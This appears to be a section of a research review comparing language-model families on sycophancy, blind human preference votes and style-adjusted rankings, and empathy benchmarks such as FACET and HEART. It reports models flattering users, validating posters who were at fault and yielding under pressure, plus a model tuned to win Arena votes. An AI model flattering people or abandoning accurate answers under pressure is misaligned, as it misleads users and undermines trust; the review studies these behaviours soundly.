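*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash through both the API and the consumer apps. It used ELEPHANT, a benchmark built from posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model answered 1,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. GPT-4o recorded whether each answer validated the poster, softened its criticism or accepted the poster's framing. Another 1,000 conflicts appeared twice, once from each side, and a model counted as morally sycophantic if it told both sides they were not at fault.

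*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight newer models respond to sustained pressure. A DeepSeek model played a user who sent five messages, pushing for a particular answer and reacting to each reply. A GLM judge then read the conversation and decided whether the model gave way, flattered the user or otherwise went beyond the evidence. The study used 390 of these scenarios and another 110 that tested whether the model acknowledged what the user had shared. In a third study, *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), models answered questions about images under pressure from the user, in single-turn and multi-turn conversations.

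| Test | Sycophancy rates, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Klem and Peters, API | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (45.4%), Gemini 3 Flash (47.1%), ChatGPT-5.3 (63.6%), DeepSeek-V4-Flash (68.3%) |
| Klem and Peters, apps | Gemini 3 Flash (57.4%), DeepSeek (60.5%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (63.8%), ChatGPT-5.3 (81.6%) |
| Pulipaka and colleagues, selected models | Grok 4.6 (26.2%), GPT-6 Astra (27.4%), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (42.3%), GLM 5.3 (55.1%), Gemini 3.8 Flash (64.4%) |
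| *Talked Out of the Truth*, single-turn | Gemini 3 Flash (about 17%), Grok 4.2 (37%) |
| *Talked Out of the Truth*, multi-turn | Grok 4.2 (11%), Gemini 3 Flash (about 24%) |

The families rank differently across these tests. Gemini had the lowest rate in the consumer apps and the highest under sustained pressure. Claude had the lowest rate through the API but came third in the apps, where it softened its criticism far more often. Grok and Gemini switched ranks between single-turn and multi-turn conversations about images, but that reversal is less certain because some of Grok's multi-turn answers were missing.

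Version differences explain part of the disagreement, since Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash may not behave alike. But the order of the models can change even when the versions stay the same. In the test with both sides of a conflict, DeepSeek told both that they were not at fault 82.3% of the time through the API and 43.0% in its app. The choice of scenarios can also put one model at a disadvantage. Pulipaka and colleagues generated two candidates for each scenario, and if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed on only one, they kept that one. This probably raised DeepSeek's failure rate compared with the other models.

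Rankings also depend on how a benchmark defines sycophancy. Klem and Peters note that ELEPHANT and an earlier benchmark, SycEval, ranked the same models in opposite orders, with Gemini the most sycophantic on SycEval and the least on ELEPHANT. SycEval challenges a model's factual answer and counts any change between right and wrong as sycophancy, even a correction. When Pulipaka and colleagues repeated its procedure on 400 questions, the GPT-4o grader flagged 93 cases, of which 46 were corrections. A Gemini grader flagged only 40 in the same answers. ELEPHANT, in turn, can count ordinary sympathy as sycophancy.

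Two studies partly agree on how the newest models rank. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports rates of "undesirable dynamics", which may not match sycophancy closely. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the rates were 13.6% for Grok 4.7, 19.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 28.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 33.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The order was the same with GPT and Gemini judges. Pulipaka and colleagues also found lower rates for Grok and GPT-6 Astra than for Gemini 3.8 Flash. This order may be recent, though, since the older Grok 4 had a rate of 62.9% in *EUDAIMONIA*, above GPT-4o's 40.2%.

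The system prompt can matter more than the model family. When Pulipaka and colleagues told models to prioritize accuracy, Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, a larger change than the 38-point gap between Gemini and Grok without the prompt. But the same prompt also made Gemini fail to respond properly to what users had shared in 41.8% of the relevant scenarios, up from 5.5%. Grok 4.6 failed in 26.4% of these scenarios even without the prompt, so its resistance to users may partly reflect a general lack of responsiveness. GPT-6 Astra was almost as resistant but failed in only 0.9%.

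## What do people notice when they do not know which model is answering?

Judge models produced most of the scores for tone, values and sycophancy described so far. People can make similar comparisons, but knowing a model's name may influence their judgment. Someone who expects Claude to be thoughtful or Grok to be rude may find those qualities in any answer with that model's name on it. A blind comparison removes this influence by hiding which model wrote which answer.

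The best-known blind comparison is Chatbot Arena, which was renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena, according to Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026). A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models respond, and the visitor votes for one or declares a tie. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) describes what each record contains: the prompt, both responses, the two models' names and the vote. Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government, shows the models' names only after the vote.

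A vote shows which response someone preferred, but not what personality they perceived or whether they could tell which model was answering. A voter may find one answer warmer and still choose the other because it solves the problem. Another may recognize a model by its emojis and vote for it out of loyalty, in which case the comparison is no longer blind. To study perceived personality and recognition, researchers have to ask people to rate the personality and guess the model.

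### Traits that voters reward

Findeis and colleagues looked for traits associated with winning votes in 10,000 English-language Arena conversations from June to August 2024. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which response in each pair showed more of a trait, and the researchers compared its choices with the voters'. They used the same strength score as in their comparison of models, but here a positive score means people tended to vote for the response with more of the trait.

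Voters favored responses with more structured formatting (0.17), more words (0.16), more factual correctness (0.11), more examples (0.10) and more confident statements (0.10). They voted against responses that were more concise (−0.09), more avoidant in tone (−0.07) or more open about their limitations (−0.05). Friendliness and enthusiasm were not among the five most rewarded traits.

These effects are modest. A strength of 0.17 could mean, for example, that the judge identified a difference in structure in half of the pairs and that the more structured response won 67% of those. The score for factual correctness is also uncertain because the judge's assessments agreed only weakly with people's on that trait. Voters may also favor structured responses for their usefulness rather than the structure itself. If someone asks for a comparison of five laptops, an answer with a table may help more.

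MultiPref, a collection of preferences from paid annotators, shows how much the choice of raters matters. Each of its 10,000 pairs of responses has two judgments from experts, two from non-experts and one from GPT-4 Turbo. The human judgments came from many people, each of whom rated only some of the pairs. The table gives two scores for each human group because Findeis and colleagues split each group's annotations into two sets.

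| Trait | Arena voters | MultiPref experts | MultiPref non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo on MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | 0.16 | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Concise | −0.09 | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

Experts and non-experts reward the same traits, but experts do so slightly less strongly. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo may rely on simpler rules of thumb. The gap between MultiPref and the Arena is larger, but it may have little to do with differences in what people prefer. If MultiPref's paired responses differ in length more often, the strength of verbosity will be higher there even if raters in both datasets like long answers equally.

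A third collection, PRISM, contains about 8,000 conversations on controversial and value-laden topics. Like Arena voters, its raters favored verbosity, confidence and factual correctness, but they preferred more polite and less casual language. This difference could come from the topics or from the raters, who were recruited to be demographically diverse.

### Adjusting rankings for style and tone

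If voters reward length and formatting, a model can climb the Arena's ranking without giving better answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post from the group behind the site, describes a statistical adjustment for this. The ordinary ranking estimates a strength β for each model from its wins and losses. The adjusted ranking also includes the differences in style between the two responses:

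probability that A wins = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The four z values are the differences in length, headers, bold text and lists, and each γ is the estimated weight of one of these differences. Because the calculation estimates β and γ together, a model that wins mainly when its responses are longer gets a lower β than it would without γ.

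LMSYS measures the difference in length relative to the two responses' combined length. A 20-token gap between responses of 520 and 500 tokens (the fragments of text that models produce) therefore counts as 20/1020, or about 0.02, while the same gap between responses of 40 and 20 tokens counts as 20/60, or about 0.33. LMSYS then puts all four features on a common scale.

Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, a length advantage of one standard deviation would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. After the rankings were adjusted for these features, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first.

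In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone to the adjustment. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted responses into five categories, from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

The raw win rates exaggerate the effect of tone, because strong models may also write more cheerfully. When the calculation included model strength and formatting, a very positive tone had a weight of only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. Tone can also correlate with answer quality. In LMArena's example of a negative response, the model lectures the user for including an unnecessary detail in a riddle about siblings and then gets the riddle wrong, so a voter could reject it for either its tone or its error. However,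 very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and the version of the post on Arena's current site suggests that this happens when users ask a model to make fun of them.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) is a newer and broader test, based on about 137,000 votes on 116 models from the French site. It measured only the text visible at the time of the vote and left out ties. A one-standard-deviation advantage in bold text went with 27% higher odds of winning on its own, 19% after controlling for other formatting, and 11% after also controlling for length and language. Bold text therefore shares much of its apparent effect with features that tend to appear alongside it. Variety of vocabulary had the largest positive association in the full analysis, at 17% higher odds, although readers can notice it only by reading the answer.

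Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Medium from 2nd to 15th, Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th and Mistral Small from 9th to 33rd. GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th, which is consistent with Findeis and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.3 Chat gives short, plain answers. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

Adjusting a ranking for style can also remove credit for substance, because a long answer may win by covering more. LMSYS acknowledges this problem. Zilinskas and colleagues checked their adjusted rankings against outside benchmarks and found no evidence that they measured capability better than the raw ones. They recommend publishing both rankings. A large gap between a model's two ranks is good evidence that its votes are related to its presentation, but it doesn't show how the model would rank if it wrote differently.

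### Llama 4 Maverick

The clearest case of a model tuned to voters' tastes is the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that competed on the Arena in April 2025. Meta had changed how it wrote, and released a different version to the public. After users questioned the results, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. Findeis and colleagues gave the public version the same prompts and had their judge compare the two versions' responses.

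The Arena version was more verbose than the public one (0.97), used more bold and italics (0.96), had a more enthusiastic tone (0.95), engaged more actively with the user (0.95) and used more personal pronouns (0.94). None of the ten Claude, GPT and Gemini versions in the same study differed this much from GPT-4o in verbosity, formatting or friendliness. The Arena version also followed requested output formats less strictly (−0.14).

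LMArena wrote in a statement quoted by Willison that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customized model "to optimize for human preference". Meta called it a chat-optimized version and said it was experimenting with many variants, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The public model appeared in 32nd place when LMArena added it, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

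The case shows that a developer can give a model a manner that suits voters, but it does not show which part of that manner won the votes. Enthusiasm attracted the most attention, but length has about eight times the weight of a very positive tone in LMArena's calculation. The two versions may also have differed in the quality of their answers. Arena ranks complicate comparisons between families because a rank can belong to a model that ordinary users cannot get.

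### Ratings from recruited participants

Arena voters choose to visit the site, and they may vote after a single exchange. Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, designed its HUMAINE study to avoid both problems. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports on 23,404 participants in the US and UK, balanced by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models side by side for at least three turns. They then picked a winner or declared a tie on task performance, communication style, interaction fluidity (how smoothly the conversation went), trust and ethics, and overall preference.

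Communication style is the dimension closest to personality, because its definition includes language, tone and personality as well as the right level of detail. People found it fairly easy to judge, with ties in 17% to 20% of comparisons, compared with 65% for trust and ethics. Grok 3 ranked 2nd among 28 models on task performance but only 8th on communication style. Petrova and colleagues rank Gemini 2.5 Pro first on every dimension in their results section, but say in their discussion that DeepSeek V3 led on communication style.

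The same model can appeal more to one age group than to another. Magistral Medium, a Mistral model, ranked first overall among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, about twice the figure for ethnicity or political affiliation.

A later report, Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, covers 51 models and 50,769 decisive votes up to June 2026. It found that a single factor explained 65% of the variation across the five ratings. This is a halo effect, in which people who like a model tend to rate it higher on everything. A model's high rank for communication style may be weak evidence about its style in particular, and the differences between a model's ratings are more informative than the ratings themselves.

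People who compared two versions of GPT-5.6 noticed more of a difference in task performance than in communication style. OpenAI released the model in July 2026 in three tiers called Sol, Terra and Luna. *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026) reports 199 conversations comparing Terra with Sol. Among raters who expressed a preference, 74% chose Terra for task performance and 61% for communication style.

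HUMAINE's results on length also differ from the Arena's. In Prolific's analysis, longer answers did slightly worse, and a one-standard-deviation advantage in length multiplied the odds of winning by 0.96. Flattery helped a little. Its multiplier was 1.33 before adjusting for the strength of each model and 1.12 after, which is enough to turn an even contest into 53 to 47.

Prolific attributes about 60% of the unadjusted effect to differences between models rather than between individual answers. A language model scored the flattery, so the usual doubts about using models as judges apply.

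Nobody has isolated why longer answers win votes in one setting but not the other. HUMAINE's participants had to read at least three rounds of answers, which may make long ones tiresome. Zilinskas and colleagues found some support for this kind of explanation, since bold text had a much weaker link with votes in conversations of several turns. But those users had chosen to continue their conversations, so they may have wanted different things than other users did.

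The Gemini family did best in the June 2026 report, taking first, second, third and fifth place. OpenAI's models were much more spread out, so how much people like "GPT" depends heavily on which model they get. In July, Bhatia ranked GPT-5.2 Chat 11th of 54 and GPT-5 42nd, and attributed the gap to conversational tuning. The two models come from different releases, which could also explain the gap, but Scale AI, which runs another preference leaderboard, found a surprisingly large gap between gpt-5-chat and gpt-5, which share a release.

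### Blind tests of GPT-4o against GPT-5

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, tested the complaint with 490 paid raters and 850 conversations. The raters wrote their own prompts about topics such as sensitive life advice, venting and casual conversation. They saw responses from chatgpt-4o-latest and gpt-5-chat-latest in random order without the models' names, applied 13 labels to each response, and rated their overall preference on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

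GPT-4o won 48% of the comparisons and GPT-5 won 43%, with 9% ties. Surge AI calls this a clear preference, but the 5-point lead is within the 95% margin of error, which is about 6 points even if all 850 conversations are independent. Some of the 490 raters must have contributed more than one conversation, which probably makes the true margin wider.

The models differed more clearly in how raters labeled their responses. Raters flagged sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's responses and 2% of GPT-5's. They described GPT-4o as more casual and GPT-5 as more professional, and they flagged more than half of each model's responses as robotic, though GPT-4o's less often. Some found GPT-4o dismissive because it seldom asked a follow-up question, while GPT-5's questions invited them to continue. Arena voters, who were not mostly looking for someone to listen, slightly disfavored responses that ended with a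 question (−0.03).

VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* reports a slight lead in the other direction, with a small majority of people who posted their results on social media preferring GPT-5. These people chose both to take the test and to share their results, so the lead is weak evidence about users in general. The prompts also included technical problems, and the site's creator told both models to write short answers without formatting. Together, the tests suggest that people who couldn't see the models' names were much more evenly divided than the public complaints implied.

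### Ratings of personality itself

Few blind studies appear to ask people to rate personality rather than choose a winner. Surge AI's labels are one example, but they compare two versions from one family. HUMAINE's pilot study covered more families. Its 514 American participants each completed six everyday tasks, such as planning meals or choosing gifts, with six models: o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1. They rated each model on 30 scales, including whether it had a distinct personality and whether that personality stayed consistent.

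Petrova and colleagues used these ratings to choose the dimensions for the main study, not to compare the six models' personalities. The raters made few fine distinctions. The 30 scales reduced to four broad factors, none of them specific to personality, and ratings of task effectiveness and reasoning were statistically indistinguishable. A questionnaire with many trait names may therefore appear to measure finer distinctions than the raters perceived.

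Two academic studies address narrower questions. In *HAL* (2026), people recruited through Prolific chatted with two models side by side and decided which felt more human. The two were randomly selected from GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Qwen2.5-14B, one trained to seem more human. Over 326 comparisons, the training made Qwen seem more human, even against GPT-4o-mini. If the three pairings were equally common, each had about 109 comparisons and a margin of error of around 9 points. Northeastern University's *Vibe Check*, which is unrelated to the VibeCheck software, describes an experiment with three versions of one assistant that differed only in the intensity of their conversational style. This design can show how style affects people but not how model families differ.

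There is even less evidence on whether people can name the model. Software often can, and Findeis and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues in which a model's responses often remained just as identifiable after another model had translated or rephrased them. None of the preference studies described here reports asking voters to guess the model, so nobody knows how many of their votes were truly blind. The creator of the GPT-4o and GPT-5 website removed formatting because it made the models too easy to tell apart, but this also removed one of the most consistent differences between models' default styles.

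## How do the families compare on warmth, empathy and emotional intelligence?

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users complained that it sounded cold. Tests of empathy and emotional intelligence cover warmth, but they often combine it with other abilities. It helps to separate recognizing emotions, reasoning about them, sounding warm, and helping someone over a conversation, because a model can be good at one and poor at another.

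Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, built a test called FACET that includes items on recognizing emotions, reasoning about them and sounding warm. In a recognition item, Mary has discovered that her husband deletes his chats with an ex-girlfriend. When he plays it down, she remarks on how happily the two are chatting and asks if she should keep out of the way. The model has to pick the emotion behind her remark from a list of 62, and the experts' answer is dissatisfaction or anger. In a reasoning item, 18-year-old Lucy walks in on her brother's classmates laughing at an old video of her performing in a bedsheet. She hasn't spoken yet, so the model has to predict her shame or embarrassment from the situation alone. In an item about sounding warm, a user is hiding in bed while their parents argue about divorce. The test rates a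 short, informal reply that asks whether the user is all right as good, and a numbered list of coping tips, such as playing soft music and breathing slowly, as poor.

Helping someone over a conversation also depends on what the two have already said. In one example from *HEART* (2026), a test built on support dialogues, someone is stuck at home while their friends move on. A good responder refers back to what the person has described and tells them they are exhausted and discouraged, not lazy, while a weak one tells them to stay positive. In harder dialogues, the person gets angrier with each message, and reassurance that suited the start may no longer fit.

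### Nine models on FACET

FACET has 480 items in both English and Chinese. Experts set a correct answer for the 300 items that cover recognition and reasoning. For the other 180, the model replies to a user, and Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the replies in pairs on five qualities: matching the user's mood, showing understanding, drawing out feelings, helping the user cope, and sounding natural. It grades each win with one to five plus signs, and clearer wins move the Elo-style ratings further.

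Lv and colleagues adapted this grading from EQ-Bench, an earlier series of tests. The first EQ-Bench tested whether models could perceive emotions in a text and judge their intensity. EQ-Bench 3 has models role-play multi-turn scenarios, such as a relationship conflict or a workplace mediation. Most FACET items call for a single reply, so its ratings are better evidence of how warm a model sounds than of how well it helps over a conversation.

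| Model | Correct answers, English | Correct answers, Chinese | Reply rating, English | Reply rating, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.4% | 64.3% | 1041 | 1088 |
| GPT-5 | 53.8% | 63.0% | 949 | 825 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.4% | 57.6% | 1079 | 994 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 49.7% | 54.2% | 1080 | 1252 |
| Grok 4 | 47.1% | 57.5% | 1089 | 975 |
| Kimi K2 | 46.9% | 51.8% | 1263 | 1214 |
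| DeepSeek R1 | 44.0% | 55.9% | 1164 | 1054 |
| GLM-4.5 | 43.7% | 46.7% | 1150 | 997 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.8% | 47.1% | 891 | 996 |

GPT-5 came second on correct answers in both languages, but eighth on replies in English and last in Chinese. Kimi K2 came sixth and seventh on correct answers, but first and second on replies. In direct comparisons of their English replies, excluding ties, GPT-5 won only 1.4%. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between correct answers and reply ratings is about −0.3 in each language. With so few models, it would have to reach about 0.7 in either direction to be statistically significant, so FACET shows no clear link in either direction.

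GLM-4.5 had the third-highest rating for English replies, but when grading suicide risk on a five-level scale, it chose the right level in only 45.6% of English cases and 33.9% of Chinese ones. Gemini was right in 72.2% and 77.2%, respectively. No model correctly identified more than 38.3% of hidden emotions like Mary's in English. A typical mistake was to read restrained annoyance as hurt.

The reply ratings agree better with one kind of reasoning item, in which the model picks the best thing to say or do in a social dilemma. The rank correlation is about 0.5 in English and 0.7 in Chinese. Kimi K2 had the highest score on these items in English, at 69.4%, and GPT-5 the second lowest, at 57.2%. The gap that Lv and colleagues describe may therefore lie mainly between naming emotions and responding to them. Some of the dilemmas have debatable answers, though. In one, a best man has seen the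 groom misbehave at the bachelor party, and the bride asks him whether he noticed anything unusual. According to the experts, he should advise her to postpone the wedding if she still has serious doubts, and suggesting that she talk to the groom is wrong.

GPT-5's low rating in English comes more from its manner than its advice. It had the second-highest rating for helping the user cope (1474, behind Kimi K2's 1602) but the lowest ratings for matching the user's mood (653) and sounding natural (604). In one Chinese test item, a woman's husband came home late on their anniversary without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then moved on to communication frameworks and a list of options, while Doubao pointed out the contrast that had hurt her.

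FACET's instructions to the judge work directly against GPT-5's style. They penalize lists in emotional contexts, and an English reply of more than 300 words needs a clearer advantage to win. These rules reflect the psychologists' view of good support, but they also mean a model could climb the ranking by writing shorter, plainer replies.

The ratings also depend on a judge, Gemini, that was itself one of the models rated. Lv and colleagues chose it after comparing seven candidate judges with three experts' labels on 75 questions. Gemini agreed with the experts most evenly across the five qualities, though GPT-5 agreed with them slightly more overall (a kappa of 0.67 against 0.64). Gemini's own replies came third in Chinese and seventh in English, so it did not obviously favor itself. The researchers also write that users find stock phrases inauthentic, but they base this on Gemini's ratings,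 as no users rated the replies.

Lv and colleagues sort most of the models into three profiles by standardizing their scores for correct answers and for replies, then subtracting one from the other. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude are "cognitive-dominant", Kimi and GLM are "interactive-dominant", and Doubao, DeepSeek and Qwen change with the language. The labels show which score is relatively higher, and the lower one can still be strong. In Chinese, for example, Gemini ranked first for correct answers and third for replies, but still counts as cognitive-dominant.

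### Models and people in support dialogues

*HEART* used conversations in which one crowd worker had played a person seeking support and another the supporter. It cut 280 of these dialogues off at an important moment and rewrote another 20 so that the seeker became hostile. Sixteen models and a pool of 12 people, some of them clinicians, then wrote the supporter's next message, with three human replies for each dialogue.

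People and judge models compared the replies in pairs, with the source of each reply hidden. Five human raters from a pool of 15 judged each pair by their own idea of a good reply. The judge models, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, followed a rubric with five dimensions: sounding like a thoughtful person, responding with empathy, picking up specific details, moving the conversation forward, and staying within the supporter's role. No judge model scored replies from its own family.

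Over 1,125 comparisons, the judge models agreed with people 78.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 79.5% of the time. Where the human raters had no clear consensus, agreement between models and people fell to 61.3%, and when the models and people disagreed, the models tended to prefer warm stock phrases that would fit any conversation. A judge model may therefore mistake a warm tone for help when the two are hardest to tell apart.

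The win rates below come from the judge models.

| Family | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5 (85.9%), o3 (79.1%), GPT-4.1 mini (62.8%), GPT-4o (48.5%) |
| Claude | Haiku 4.5 (69.6%), Sonnet 4.5 (62.9%), Sonnet 3.7 (59.4%), Opus 4 (49.2%) |
| Kimi | K2 (62.2%) |
| Gemini | 3 Pro Preview (45.2%), 2.5 Pro (39.5%), 2.5 Flash (25.1%) |
| Llama | 4 Maverick (28.4%), 3.1 405B (24.2%), 3.1 70B (13.8%) |

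All three Gemini versions scored below every GPT and Claude version. The four Claude scores all fall between the highest and lowest GPT scores, so those two families are harder to rank. Polaris 4.0, a healthcare model, won 80.1% and ranked second overall. Its developer, Hippocratic AI, employs some of the researchers, so an independent test of Polaris would be stronger evidence.

More capable models generally did better. Ratings in *HEART* correlated at 0.70 with an index of general ability. But o3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had very different win rates despite having the same index score, so general ability can't explain the whole gap between their families.

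The best of the three human replies to each dialogue won 53.0% of its comparisons, ranking below eight of the models. Human raters also tended to prefer the models, choosing the model's reply over a person's 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%, with the rest ties. The models relied heavily on a few strategies, mainly reassurance, acknowledgment and encouragement, while people used a wider mix. With hostile seekers, people more often set boundaries or named the tension, and the leading models no longer had an advantage over people. Twenty dialogues are too few to support a firm conclusion.

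*HEART* tests whether a single new reply at the end of each dialogue fits the conversation so far. It does not test whether a model can keep helping over the next ten messages, or whether the person feels better afterwards. The researchers likewise distinguish support that sounds empathetic to a reader from support that a person experiences as empathetic.

### Human empathy tests given to models

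Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy (understanding what someone else thinks and feels) from affective empathy (sharing the feeling). *Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) measured both in 11 models between June and November 2024, using tests designed for humans.

The larger models did well on written tests of cognitive empathy. On one, where the task is to say what someone would feel in a described situation, GPT-4o scored 80%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 73% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 71%. Psychology students had averaged 71% in earlier research. All three models also got perfect scores on stories about white lies, double bluffs and misunderstandings. Williams and Rosman count these perfect scores as outperforming humans, although the human groups were schoolchildren and the highest-scoring group was eight years old.

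The results were different with pictures. On a test that shows only people's eyes, GPT-4o averaged 83% and Claude 40%, compared with 67% for a group of master's students. Gemini recognized 81% of the angry eyes but only 6% of the happy ones. So even recognizing an emotion, the simplest of the four abilities, can depend on whether the model is shown text or a picture.

Williams and Rosman measured affective empathy with the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, on which people rate how often statements about sharing others' feelings apply to them. GPT-4o scored 14, Claude 12.5 and Gemini 12, while psychology students averaged about 44.5. The researchers conclude that language models have far less affective empathy than people because they have no genuine emotional experience.

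The questionnaire cannot support that conclusion, because it is a self-report, and a model that denies having feelings may still treat users well. The scores are also hard to explain as honest denials. The standard version has 16 statements, each scored from 0 for "never" to 4 for "always", and half describe a lack of empathy, so their scores are reversed. A model that answered "never" to everything would score 8 × 0 + 8 × 4 = 32. Five of the 11 models scored 0, which would require answering "never" to every empathetic statement and "always" to every unempathetic one. It seems more likely that refusals counted as zeros or that nobody reversed the scores for the unempathetic statements. Either way, a two-point spread among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini gives no reason to think that one family is more empathetic than another.

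### Where the family orders agree

The table compares the four families that appear in both FACET and *HEART*. For *HEART* it uses each family's best version.

| Ability | Source | Order, highest first |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing and reasoning, both languages | Lv and colleagues | Gemini, GPT, Claude, Kimi |
| Understanding emotions in written situations | Williams and Rosman | GPT, Claude, Gemini (Kimi not tested) |
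| Replying to a message, English | Lv and colleagues | Kimi, Claude, Gemini, GPT |
| Replying to a message, Chinese | Lv and colleagues | Kimi, Gemini, Claude, GPT |
| Continuing a support dialogue, English | *HEART* | GPT, Claude, Kimi, Gemini |

GPT came ahead of Claude in each test of recognition and reasoning, though by less than half a percentage point on FACET's English items. Kimi came ahead of Gemini in all three tests of replies, but this result is based on a single Kimi version. No other pair of families kept the same order across all three. Claude came ahead of Gemini in both English tests of replies, narrowly in FACET and clearly in *HEART*.

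The largest disagreement is over GPT-5, which ranked last in FACET and first in *HEART*. The difference most likely comes from the instructions. *HEART* used a system prompt that told every model to act as a supportive listener, acknowledge feelings and write one to three sentences, which left GPT-5 no room for the menus of options that hurt it in FACET. Its strengths and weaknesses look much the same in both tests, however. Judges in *HEART* rated it best at picking up specific details but only sixth at sounding like a thoughtful person. GPT-5 could evidently write good supportive messages when instructed to, but its default style was less suited to upset users. The *HEART* ranking therefore shows what models can do on request and is weak evidence about their default character.

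### The dispute over the cost of warmth

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested whether making a model warmer also makes it less accurate. They studied Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o. They took 1,617 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's answers in the voice of a close, caring friend, with the facts unchanged. They then retrained each model on these answers and compared it with the original.

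The warm versions made more mistakes on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the average increase was 7.4 points, although the abstract reports increases of 10 to 30. When users stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm versions had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals. The gap was 11.9 points when users said they were sad, compared with 6.8 for plain questions.

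Retraining can damage a model whatever the style of the new answers, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm versions refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Two models retrained on cold, direct versions of the same answers had error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than the originals. Telling these two models to be warm in a system prompt also raised errors, but less consistently.

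Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training conversations caused most of the decline. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and retrained three models of about 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They trained one version of each on the original ChatGPT answers, another on warm rewrites, and a third on rewrites in a tone chosen to suit the subject.

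The models trained on the original answers also became less accurate. Both teams tested factual accuracy with TruthfulQA (misconceptions), TriviaQA and MedQA (medicine). Accuracy on these three tests fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the original answers and 5.9 points after training on the warm ones. The warm rewriting therefore didn't reduce accuracy further on average, though it did on some tests. For example, the warm Llama and Qwen models each scored 4 points lower on TriviaQA than the versions trained on the original answers.

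This doesn't refute the earlier study, because the cold models of Ibrahim and colleagues had learned from the same conversations without losing much accuracy. Several differences could explain why the two controls conflict. The cold models had 32 and 70 billion parameters, and smaller models may be easier to damage. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations. Their control models were also trained on ChatGPT's original answers, which may have contained mistakes or habits that differed from what the models already did, while the cold models were trained on answers rewritten by GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues made TruthfulQA and MedQA multiple-choice, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had models answer in their own words, which gives a warm tone more room to affect the content. Training large and small models on original, cold and warm answers, with the same number of conversations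 each time, would settle most of this.

Shi and colleagues' results also provide some evidence that warmth can do harm when a model applies it to everything. Warm training did much less harm to accuracy when they used a second, smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. But scores on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise says it believes, fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. With both training sets, all three models scored higher on MASK when the tone varied with the task than when it was always warm. Reduced warmth may not fully explain this difference, because the varied tone in the smaller set included firm replies to users who were looking for agreement, which may have taught honesty directly.

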